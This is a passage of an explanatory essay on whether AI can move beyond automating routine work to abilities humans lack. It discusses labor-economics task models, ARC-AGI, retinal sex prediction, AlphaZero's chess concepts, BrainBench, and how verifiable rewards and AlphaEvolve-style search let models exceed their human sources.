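# Can AI do more than automate simple tasks? Tests of capabilities that humans lack

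## What is the difference between automating routine work and doing something new?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems for tasks that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, diagnosing a disease or proving a theorem. Automation means handing a task over from people to machines, usually because the machines do it faster or more cheaply. Much of AI automates work that people already knew how to do. But AI systems have also begun to produce results that no person had reached. Some people regard these results as automation of harder work, while others see a different kind of ability. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about where automation ends and something new begins, a line that economists and computer scientists have drawn in quite different places.

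### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots built on language models. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back. This repeats until the model returns an answer or the budget runs out.

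A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The makers of most benchmarks know the right answers beforehand. An open problem is a precisely stated question that specialists have published and nobody has yet answered, so researchers have no known answer to grade against. They need either expert readers or a verifier, which is a program that checks a proposed answer without knowing the answer in advance. For example, finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number can be impractically slow, but a verifier can multiply two candidates and check whether the result matches.

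The usual verifier for proofs is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician or a model writes both the theorem and its proof as Lean code, and the computer accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Lean cannot check that the coded theorem is the one its author intended, so a person still has to read the theorem's statement.

Verifiers can also be used to train a model without showing it correct solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely.

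### Routine and non-routine tasks

The oldest of these distinctions comes from labor economics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why firms that bought computers also hired more college graduates. They started from what computers do, and called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. This has little to do with how dull or simple the work is. Bookkeeping calculations are routine, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line.

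Non-routine tasks are those whose rules nobody can write down. The three economists drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." A driver knows how to steer through city traffic but could not tell a programmer the exact steps. From the start, Autor and colleagues classed scientific work, such as forming and testing hypotheses, as non-routine, along with driving, reading scrawled handwriting, medical diagnosis, and legal writing.

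Their formal model defines output as Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labor, C is computer capital, N is non-routine labor and β lies between 0 and 1. Because computer capital is added to routine labor, the two are perfect substitutes, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computers. Non-routine labor multiplies the routine term, so it becomes more productive as routine input increases. The equation has no term for machines that do non-routine work.

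This model fits the changes in work in the late twentieth century well. Autor and colleagues matched descriptions of job tasks to American employment data from 1960 to 1998 and ranked each year's average task content against the 1960 distribution. Routine cognitive work rose from the 50th percentile in 1960 to about the 53rd in 1970, then fell to the 44th by 1998, while non-routine analytic work climbed to the 59th. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerized fastest. They estimated that the model could account for 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

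The 2003 paper did badly as a forecast of what machines would be able to do, although it had confined its claim to what computers could do "at present." The economist Daniel Susskind collected counterexamples. A kind of driverless car, with a low level of autonomy, appeared two years after the paper. In 2015, Autor said that identifying a bird species from a fleeting glimpse resisted automation, and an app that did it came out later that year.

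The failed predictions have two possible explanations, and Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, thought economists had noticed only one. Autor and others held that machine learning had uncovered the tacit rules people follow by inferring them from examples. On that account, driving was more routine than it looked. Susskind objected that a machine need not follow human rules at all. The early Google car steered largely by comparing its sensor readings with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, which human drivers don't do. If machines can do a task by other means, then people's inability to explain their own method no longer limits automation. Susskind proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable," meaning whether someone can compose any routine that lets a machine perform it.

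This seems right about the cars, but for systems that learn from data the two explanations are hard to tell apart. One of Susskind's examples is a program that used 129,450 past cases to judge whether a patch of skin was cancerous, as accurately as dermatologists. It may have learned the doctors' tacit rules or found different ones. Susskind grants in a footnote that such systems are opaque. His replacement term also gives no independent way to tell in advance which tasks are routinisable, so it is more useful for explaining past surprises than for predicting the next one.

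Autor has since partly changed his view. In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) describe AI as the first machine that can make high-stakes, one-off expert decisions at scale, where following rules is not enough. But neither this change nor Susskind's objection settles whether AI does anything new, because non-routine work isn't necessarily new. Dermatologists, for example, were already diagnosing skin cancer.

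### Automation, assistance and autonomy

François Chollet, an AI researcher, distinguishes automating routine work from doing something new by how a system handles the unfamiliar. He explained this in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, published in his newsletter, *Sparks in the Wind*, in November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, he names three kinds of AI.

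- Cognitive automation puts human abstractions into software and uses the software for tasks people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand, or they can fit a curve to a dense sample of labeled examples. Chollet likens the fitted curve to an "interpolative database" that returns points lying between the ones it learned from.
- Cognitive assistance uses the same technology to help a person perceive, understand or decide. An image generator working alone is automation, and becomes assistance once a designer has it inside a drawing program.
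- Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that sets its own goals and adapts to circumstances its makers never foresaw.

Chollet put nearly all the AI of 2022 in the first group and called the third science fiction. He argued that the two differ in "adaptability to the unknown." Automation can at best handle known kinds of variation in known tasks.

This claim came with a test, a benchmark called ARC-AGI that Chollet had published in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the definition of intelligence behind the benchmark, which is how efficiently a system acquires skills at unknown tasks. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent in simple video games with no instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. In remarks that Fast Company Middle East published in March 2026, Chollet said models were "lost" in these games because they relied on memorization and retrieval.

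In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organizers' standard software, which let the model keep notes, and 99.9% with a different setup that also preserved its internal reasoning state between steps. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Chollet had already credited OpenAI's o3 model, in a December 2024 comment reproduced by Willison (2024), with an ability to adapt to novel tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

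So AI can now adapt to situations its makers did not plan for, at least in games of this kind, contrary to the 2022 verdict. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure the rest of what Chollet meant by autonomy, such as a system choosing its own goals and existing for its own sake. The games are also unfamiliar only to the player, since their designers know the rules and ordinary people can work them out. A perfect score is good evidence that models do more than retrieve what they have memorized, but it adds nothing to human knowledge.

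### Sharing knowledge and creating it

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham separates large language models (LLMs) by whether their value comes from passing on what some people already know (knowledge-sharing) or producing results nobody had before (knowledge-creating).

He explains the difference with a graph. The horizontal axis shows tasks, and the height of each curve is one person's cost of doing each task. Each of three people has a curve that is lowest at that person's specialty. A knowledge-sharing model has learned from all three, so its curve follows whichever of theirs is lowest at each task. If person i can do task t at cost cᵢ(t), the model's cost is the minimum of cᵢ(t) over all i, so it matches the best human at each task but never beats that human. A knowledge-creating model has a cost below that minimum for at least some tasks.

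A model on the lower edge of the human curves, which roughly matches experts across many fields, is already unlike any person, since nobody is a good lawyer, cardiologist and plumber at once. It can be very useful to people working outside their own field. Cunningham expects such a model to be used mostly by people early in their careers, by experts asking about subjects outside their own, and in well-documented areas such as popular programming languages. He thinks the data on actual use fit this. He also expects extra computing to add little, because one query gets roughly what an expert would say and a hundred more barely improve on it. With a model that creates knowledge, it can be worth using billions of tokens on a single problem if the solution applies widely enough.

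Cunningham links the two types to how models are trained. Models that learn from human judgments rarely surpass the people who made those judgments, whereas training against the world, such as by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has no such built-in limit. He calls the division a continuum. Because each task has its own curve, a single model can follow the human minimum in tax law and fall below it in designing algorithms.

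The costs on Cunningham's vertical axis depend on which methods, or "recipes," somebody knows. A drop in cost belongs in his second category only if it comes from a better recipe, not from cheap electricity or a faster chip. If price were all that mattered, a pocket calculator would count as creating knowledge, because it multiplies for a tiny fraction of what the cheapest clerk would charge.

### Routineness, difficulty and novelty are separate

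These three properties are separate, though arguments about AI often confuse them. For example, a machine can do something hard without doing something new.

Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how easy people find it. Almost no one can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, yet this is as routine as a task can be, and a calculator from the 1970s does it better than any person. Reading a scrawled check is trivial for most adults, but in 2003 it was a textbook example of a non-routine task.

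A task can be hard without being new. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Few people alive could have done that, but strong players had always beaten champions. Deep Blue did the same task by a different method, searching some 200 million possible moves a second, which is why it is one of Susskind's main examples.

A new result can also be easy to get. Suppose a bakery wants a forecast of next month's bread sales. The answer is literally new because nobody has worked it out before, but a competent model needs no new idea to find it. The model will recognize an ordinary forecasting problem and apply a standard statistical method. Cunningham thinks a great many problems look unique but reduce to one of a small number of standard problems, each with a known best method. He concludes that a test made of fresh questions may measure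 little more than whether a model can match each question to a standard problem. Test makers can respond by inventing problems too strange to match, or by asking for progress on the standard problems themselves. Open problems suit the second approach because specialists have already said in print that they want the answer and do not have it.

### Automating an ancient economy

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) uses a thought experiment to argue that this difference matters outside computer science. He imagines that 3,500 years ago Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, and a team of engineers built machines that took over every job Greeks did at the time. The machines herded sheep, made pots, wove tunics, repaired carts, burned incense and chanted over the sick.

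Labor productivity would soar, and the Greeks could live at leisure. But they would still have clay pots, carts and incense, and they would still die of the same diseases. An unlimited, free supply of the goods they already had would not give them trains or antibiotics. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have created since then came from goods and services that not even ancient kings could buy. He adds that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

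Brynjolfsson used the story to argue for augmentation, meaning technology that lets people do things they never could before, and against building machines that merely copy human skills. He also saw that researchers keep choosing to copy because they have proof that a task people already do is possible and useful, but no such proof for a task nobody has ever done.

The machines in the story do every job except Daedalus's own, which is inventing. If they could also invent, the Greeks might get trains and antibiotics through automation, and the choice between automating and augmenting would no longer be a choice between old goods and new ones.

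## What would count as a capability that humans lack?

Whether a machine can do something that humans can't depends on which humans the comparison includes. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so a program that reads one correctly outperforms them, but it may still do worse than a radiologist. Even if it outperforms every radiologist working alone, three radiologists who discuss each difficult case for an hour might do better.

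### Which people to compare with

Published definitions compare AI with very different groups of people. *A Definition of AGI* requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to match one well-educated adult. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks a system against adults who already have the skill being tested. For example, it ranks a program that writes English only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

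*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets the highest standard. It describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organizations of people. According to i-SCOOP's summary of the report, also titled *From AGI to ASI*, such a system would have to achieve more than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could in a decade of work on a single problem. The experts may use only technology from 2010 or earlier, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to do the work.

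Benchmark makers are often less careful about human comparisons. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, meaning people's score on the same test, and only one stated a time limit for those people. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark quality, asks makers to say whether their human score comes from average people or experts, and exempts tasks that no human can complete. For claims of superhuman language skills, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends publishing each person's answers so readers can compare a machine with the best human as well as the average one.

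### Five grades

Claims that AI goes beyond people come in at least five grades, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The machine does work that people already do, but faster or more cheaply.
2. It does familiar work on a scale that nobody would have paid people for.
3. It covers more fields than any one person knows, although in each field somebody knows as much.
4. It does a task that people also do, and does it better than the best of them.
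5. It reaches a result that no person had reached, or detects something that no person could perceive.

One way to tell automation from a new capability is to ask what an employer could have bought before the machine existed. Cheaper and faster work is automation, since the employer was already paying people for it. Doing more of the same work can also fairly be called automation. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. Security engineers know how to do each of these jobs, but there wasn't enough money to do them all. Large-scale software verification, in which models write checkable proofs that programs behave correctly, is a similar case.

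Whether breadth counts as a capability that humans lack depends more on whom the model is compared with. No single person could match a model with expertise in many fields, but an employer could have hired one expert for each field. A skeptic can therefore say that the model automates the work of a panel of experts.

The skeptic has a weaker case when a machine beats the best person. A chess program does automate an existing task, but no employer could have hired a human who plays as well as the strongest programs. At the fifth grade, there was no human performance to automate.

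Showing that no person had reached a result doesn't show that no person could have. A question may be open because generations of specialists failed to answer it, or because few of them ever tried. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), Epoch AI judged that AI's mathematical insights so far were all of a kind that humans regularly have. That judgment is relevant to whether AI's solutions use new techniques or recombine known ones, but a result nobody had before is new in either case.

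Morris and colleagues use a single grade, "Superhuman," both for outperforming every human and for having abilities that humans lack. Their scale rises from "Emerging," about the level of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "Superhuman," which they define as outperforming 100% of humans. They add that a superhuman system might have abilities that "qualitatively differ from existing human skills," and that these would by definition exceed what anyone can do. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large amounts of data, and communicating with animals.

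This definition is reasonable, but it merges two cases that need different evidence. Researchers can show that a machine beats the best person only by having the two compete, but to show that it does something no person can do, they need a way to check its answers without relying on human judgment. Morris and colleagues also don't say whether the humans may use tools, which can change who wins.

### Seeing a patient's sex in the retina

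The clearest example of detecting what people could not perceive involves photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists check these photographs for signs of disease, but they had never learned to tell from them whether a patient was a man or a woman.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict traits that included each patient's recorded sex. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which training changes little by little until the outputs fit the examples. When tested on new patients, the network had a 97% chance of giving a random man's photograph a higher "male" score than a random woman's (an AUC of 0.97), compared with 50% for guessing.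 Another network's age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with about 7 years for always guessing the average age.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the result with an AUC of 0.93. The model's accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from an outside source, so part of what it learned did not carry over to new patients.

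Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's retina and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. A group of 31 people with no experience of such photographs was right 52.0% of the time.

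To find something they could teach, the researchers then trained their own network on a much smaller collection of photographs and studied visualizations of what influenced its decisions. The visualizations suggested 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Nine appeared in a new set of 100 photographs, and five of those appeared again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in men.

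After about 15 minutes of training on these differences, the ophthalmologists picked correctly 65.9% of the time and the non-experts 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an earlier study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals after being shown the right feature. Finding out where to look seems to be the hard part, and years of examining retinas had not helped the ophthalmologists do it.

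People learned only some of the skill, though. An AUC is also the expected score on a test of picking from pairs, so the doctors' 65.9% compares fairly directly with the 2017 network's 97%, although the photographs differed. Delavari and colleagues' network got AUCs of only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets, so their students may have learned nearly everything they could from it. It is still unclear what the stronger networks use. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, from March 2026, calls the specific features elusive.

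Researchers learned from the network that the retina contains this information. Doctors could already find the same facts about a patient in the patient's file, so researchers could check the network's answers against the files, even though no doctor could confirm them by looking at the picture.

### Protein structures and chess

An AI system's grade can depend on which human ability it is compared with, as protein structure shows. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, scientists could measure a protein's shape in the laboratory, often with months of work, but could not reliably predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts these shapes better than the world's top scientists.

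AlphaFold can predict protein structures in a way that no scientist working only from the sequence could. A laboratory with a year and a budget could often have measured the same structure, so AlphaFold's advantage over the laboratory is mostly speed and scale. Unlike the ophthalmologists, biologists did not learn the skill afterward, and they use the predictions without being able to make them by hand.

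People were already highly skilled at chess before machines surpassed them. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games or advice. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out that a machine can be superhuman because of sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning about what people already know, or knowledge that people don't have. Nobody can learn to calculate as fast as Deep Blue, but people might be able to learn a machine's new reasoning or knowledge.

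Researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for "concepts," which are directions in the space of its internal numbers that correspond to a particular plan of play. They kept a concept only if it helped another AI program choose better moves and contained information missing from human games. They then gave chess positions that illustrated each concept as puzzles to four grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

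Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. The fourth player solved one more puzzle out of 16 than before. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practiced without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

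The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas new and others "not natural." In one line of play, AlphaZero gave up its queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop, then went on developing its other pieces. The lesson on one concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material, did not work. A grandmaster who had found the right move before the lesson missed a similar one after it. Still, humans can probably learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, though the best players in the world had not found them on their own.

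### Predicting the results of experiments

These systems were each built for one task or a narrow family of tasks. BrainBench tested general language models on a task where people had expertise but no one could be sure of the answer. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example from a decrease to an increase. The task was to pick the real summary.

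The researchers measured the perplexity of each version, which is how poorly the model predicts the text, and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. They did not ask the models any questions. For a text of t tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ)), where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i given the tokens before it.

The models averaged 81.4%, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human score rose to 66.2% when only the fifth of people who rated themselves most expert on each item were counted. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they were also using the background and methods.

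The models might have memorized the results, because the studies had already been published. Luo and colleagues found no statistical signs of this, and the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model that the team trained only on neuroscience literature, excluding the test items, also beat the experts. According to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), even models trained on backward text excelled at the test, which suggests that they learn general patterns without reading as a person would.

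BrainBench combines the third and fourth grades. The models had processed more literature than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they used it better than the average expert. The published averages don't show that the models beat the best neuroscientist, which Morris and colleagues' definition would require. The models also didn't reach any new results, because neuroscientists had already run all of these experiments.

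Luo and colleagues did not try to teach people the skill, and it would probably be harder to teach than a few facts about blood vessels. If the advantage comes from many weak signals scattered across thousands of papers, there may be no short rule to teach. The difficulty of items for models also correlated only weakly with their difficulty for people (0.15). Models and people therefore tend to make different mistakes, which makes the models useful partners.

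### Why language models were the disputed case

By 2023, machines had surpassed people in several narrow fields. But that year Morris and colleagues placed no general system above "Emerging," the level they assigned to ChatGPT.

Part of the reason is the limit on learning from human judgments that Cunningham described. AlphaZero learned from the results of games instead, and the retinal networks learned from patients' records. When a language model gave a good answer, a skeptic could reasonably suspect that somebody had already written it down. Human preferences might even limit what a model can do. On BrainBench, models tuned for conversation did worse than the same models without the tuning, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the tuning hinders scientific inference.

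A capability that humans lack is harder to prove in essays and advice than in chess. A chess program can win with a move that no spectator understands, but a human has to judge essays and advice, and may not recognize an answer better than their own.

AlphaFold's success implies little about whether machines can do law or write software. But Cunningham notes that researchers can adapt discovery methods built on language models fairly quickly to almost any problem of finding the best solution by some measure. If a general model surpasses people in one field, the next question is which fields will follow. Genewein and colleagues' examples from 2026 include an OpenAI system's proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time.

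## Why did language models discover so little until 2025, and what changed?

In April 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *Questions about the Future of AI* that language models had memorized nearly every known fact, but they "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery." This puzzled him because he thought that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would keep noticing connections.

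Patel had been asking this for over a year. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced an earlier version of the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). In that version, someone who knows the medical literature notices that two things cause the same symptom and sees a possible cure. Cowen had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them," but by February 2025 he was less sure.

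Patel was nearly right about the facts. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the company's researchers had used a language model to make progress on an open scientific problem in 2023. Google had also been running its data centers for more than a year with a scheduling rule that a language-model system had found, but Patel could not have known this because Google announced it about three weeks after his post. Even so, these cases were rare, both came from systems that researchers had built around a model, and no chatbot was known to have noticed a cure.

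### Explanations offered at the time

One explanation was that language models imitate people. A model first learns by predicting the next token of human text, so it does best when it reproduces what people write. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the natural expectation that such a model won't outperform the people who produced its data, but also reports exceptions.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thought language models discovered little because they were too obedient. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher because he was good at predicting exam questions and bad at doubting what he had learned. He argued that AI companies were training the same kind of student, and that the result would be "a country of yes-men on servers." Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything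 in his "training dataset" to propose that the Earth goes around the sun, but a benchmark with known answers gives a model no credit for contradicting what it was trained on.

One explanation, from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, is that models do nothing between prompts. A person may have an idea in the shower about a problem from last week. According to *LLM Daydreaming*, models lack this background thinking and are also "frozen," meaning that their weights (the adjustable numbers set in training) do not change with experience. Branwen proposed a loop that repeatedly picks two concepts at random, asks one model for links between them and another to discard the bad ones, and saves the rest as material for later rounds. The loop would be expensive because most pairs would produce nothing useful.

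Patel also reported two answers from other people. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that humans miss obvious connections too. Few people notice that "vacation" comes from vacating the city until somebody tells them. To make a connection, a person or a model has to think of both ideas at once, and there are far too many pairs to try. A commenter named Eric Schmidt (not the former head of Google) doubted that well-read people had missed many easy discoveries in the published record.

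Patel did not accept either answer. He replied that people find such connections while knowing much less than a model. He added that people can't have exhausted the possible pairs of facts, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of facts, and a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. This second reply is weaker than it looks, since having many pairs doesn't mean that many are worth connecting. Patel guessed that the cause was inefficient learning. Models need vastly more data than a person to learn the same skill, and he suspected that creativity and efficient learning are nearly the same thing.

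Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If imitation is the limit, models need another kind of training. If the problem is frozen weights, models should keep learning while they work on a problem. If there are simply too many combinations, searching more of them might be enough. Researchers tried all three. Wolf's complaint is harder to test this way because it concerns the questions that models generate, and all three remedies start from a question that a person has chosen.

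### How a model can outperform the people it imitates

Imitating people limits a model less than it might seem, because the model imitates many people at once. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a model can outperform every person who produced its training data. It can average out their errors, pick the right expert for each question, or combine what different experts know.

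Averaging works like a vote. Suppose three doctors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one doctor. With five such doctors, the vote would be right 83.7% of the time, and with 25, about 98%. But if the doctors all learned the same mistake from the same textbook, voting would not correct it.

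A language model can get the same effect without holding a vote. If 70% of its sources answer "yes," it learns to give "yes" a probability of about 70%. A setting called temperature controls how it picks an answer from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, so it errs about as often as its sources. Near 0, it always picks the most likely answer, which is the majority's. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model on games by players rated 1000, and it played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should score about 95% against them.

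Abreu and colleagues tested the idea on made-up facts, so that the model could not already know the answers. They took the structure of a real database, replaced every name with a fictional one, and created simulated experts who each had some of the facts wrong. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, a small model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This worked because about 20 experts agreed on the right name for each answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong names. It would fail on yes-or-no questions, where the 80 wrong experts would all give the same answer.

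Picking the right expert works even when most people share a misconception, as long as people write more about what they know. Lawyers write most of the text about law, so a model that imitates legal text mostly imitates lawyers. For two experts a and b, the condition is that

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0,

where r is how well an expert answers a given question, g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over all questions. In words, the better expert on a subject must tend to be the one who writes more about it. In the simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts.

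Combining knowledge is closest to what Patel had in mind. Suppose one expert knows that Mira's teacher was Tolan, and another knows that Tolan was born in Vesk. Neither can say where Mira's teacher was born, but a model trained on both facts might. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, although it recalled nearly all the separate facts. When it could write out the intermediate step ("Mira's teacher was Tolan"), it answered more than 60% correctly.

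So a model may know two facts and still fail to combine them, especially if it has to answer immediately. This fits Alexander's answer to Patel quite well. Making a discovery is also harder than the test, because each test question told the model which two facts to connect. But the tested model had only about a billion weights, far fewer than a leading system of 2025.

None of these methods gets a model very far past human knowledge. A model that averages its sources or picks experts among them matches what a well-run panel of those sources could have said. A model that combines facts can reach conclusions that no source had reached, but only ones that follow from what the sources knew. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery," in which a model learns to do something that none of its sources could do.

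### Why an automatic check removes the human ceiling

The difference is what training rewards. A model trained to imitate does best by matching its sources, while one trained on human ratings does best by pleasing the raters. An answer too good for the raters to recognize therefore gets no more reward than one that merely convinces them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from running a check on the answer.

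Suppose the task is to write a fast program. The check runs each attempt, confirms that its output is correct and measures the time. If R(a) is the reward for attempt a, training changes the model's weights to raise the average of R(a) over the model's own attempts. This formula doesn't include a human answer, so a program that runs in 1,100 microseconds gets a higher reward than one that takes 1,300, even if no engineer knows how to write it.

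The model still has to succeed sometimes. If only one attempt in a billion passes the check, every attempt in training will fail and there will be nothing to reinforce. Patel notes that this kind of training works best when the reward also rises for partial improvements, and that smarter models need less of this help because they make better guesses when stuck. Imitation still matters partly because a model that has learned what people know starts close enough to good answers for some of its attempts to work.

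The growth of reinforcement learning roughly coincides with the increase in discoveries. Early in 2025, according to Patel, Amodei had written that AI companies were spending only about $1 million on reinforcement learning, compared with hundreds of millions on the first stage of training. In February 2026 Cunningham wrote that training against the world had become much more popular over the previous 18 months, and that discoveries had increased too. The evaluation group METR returned to Patel's question in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) and offered the same shift as one possible explanation. It is hard to be more certain because researchers were also building elaborate search systems around the models.

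### AlphaEvolve: propose, run, score, repeat

The best known of these systems is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as an evolutionary coding agent. It can use a check to find new results without changing the language model at all. It works like this:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple program that solves it badly, plus an evaluator, which is a verifier that returns a score.
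2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger, slower one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The best of the correct programs go into a database, and the process returns to step 2.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator selecting which survive. If the system kept only the top-scoring program, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system avoids this by, for example, evolving separate populations or keeping programs that differ in length or complexity. The loop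 resembles Branwen's daydreaming, except that a measured score replaces the second model's assessment.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method, which works for complex numbers, takes 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system tried 54 matrix sizes, matched the best known result for 38 and beat it for 14.

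Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. These figures are more informative than the 4×4 result because they include the problems on which the system made no progress.

The savings inside Google came from the same loop:

- The scheduling rule for data centers recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average.
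- A better way to split up large matrix multiplications made one important piece of code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
- Code for FlashAttention, a standard component of language models, ran up to 32.5% faster.
- A simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of one of Google's AI chips.

Some of this is automation. Google DeepMind says the system replaced weeks of expert work on such code with days of automated experiments, so engineers could have done at least part of it. FlashAttention is less clear, because engineers normally leave code at that level to automatic tools. The 48-multiplication method clearly goes beyond automation, because people could have looked for it since 1969 and had not found it.

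Other researchers soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on Google's private models. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

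### TTT-Discover: learning from a single problem

AlphaEvolve's prompts improve as its database fills up, but its language model is still frozen, so the model doesn't learn from its failed attempts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment without taking in the ideas behind it. The paper's method, TTT-Discover, continues to train the model on its own attempts while it works on the problem.

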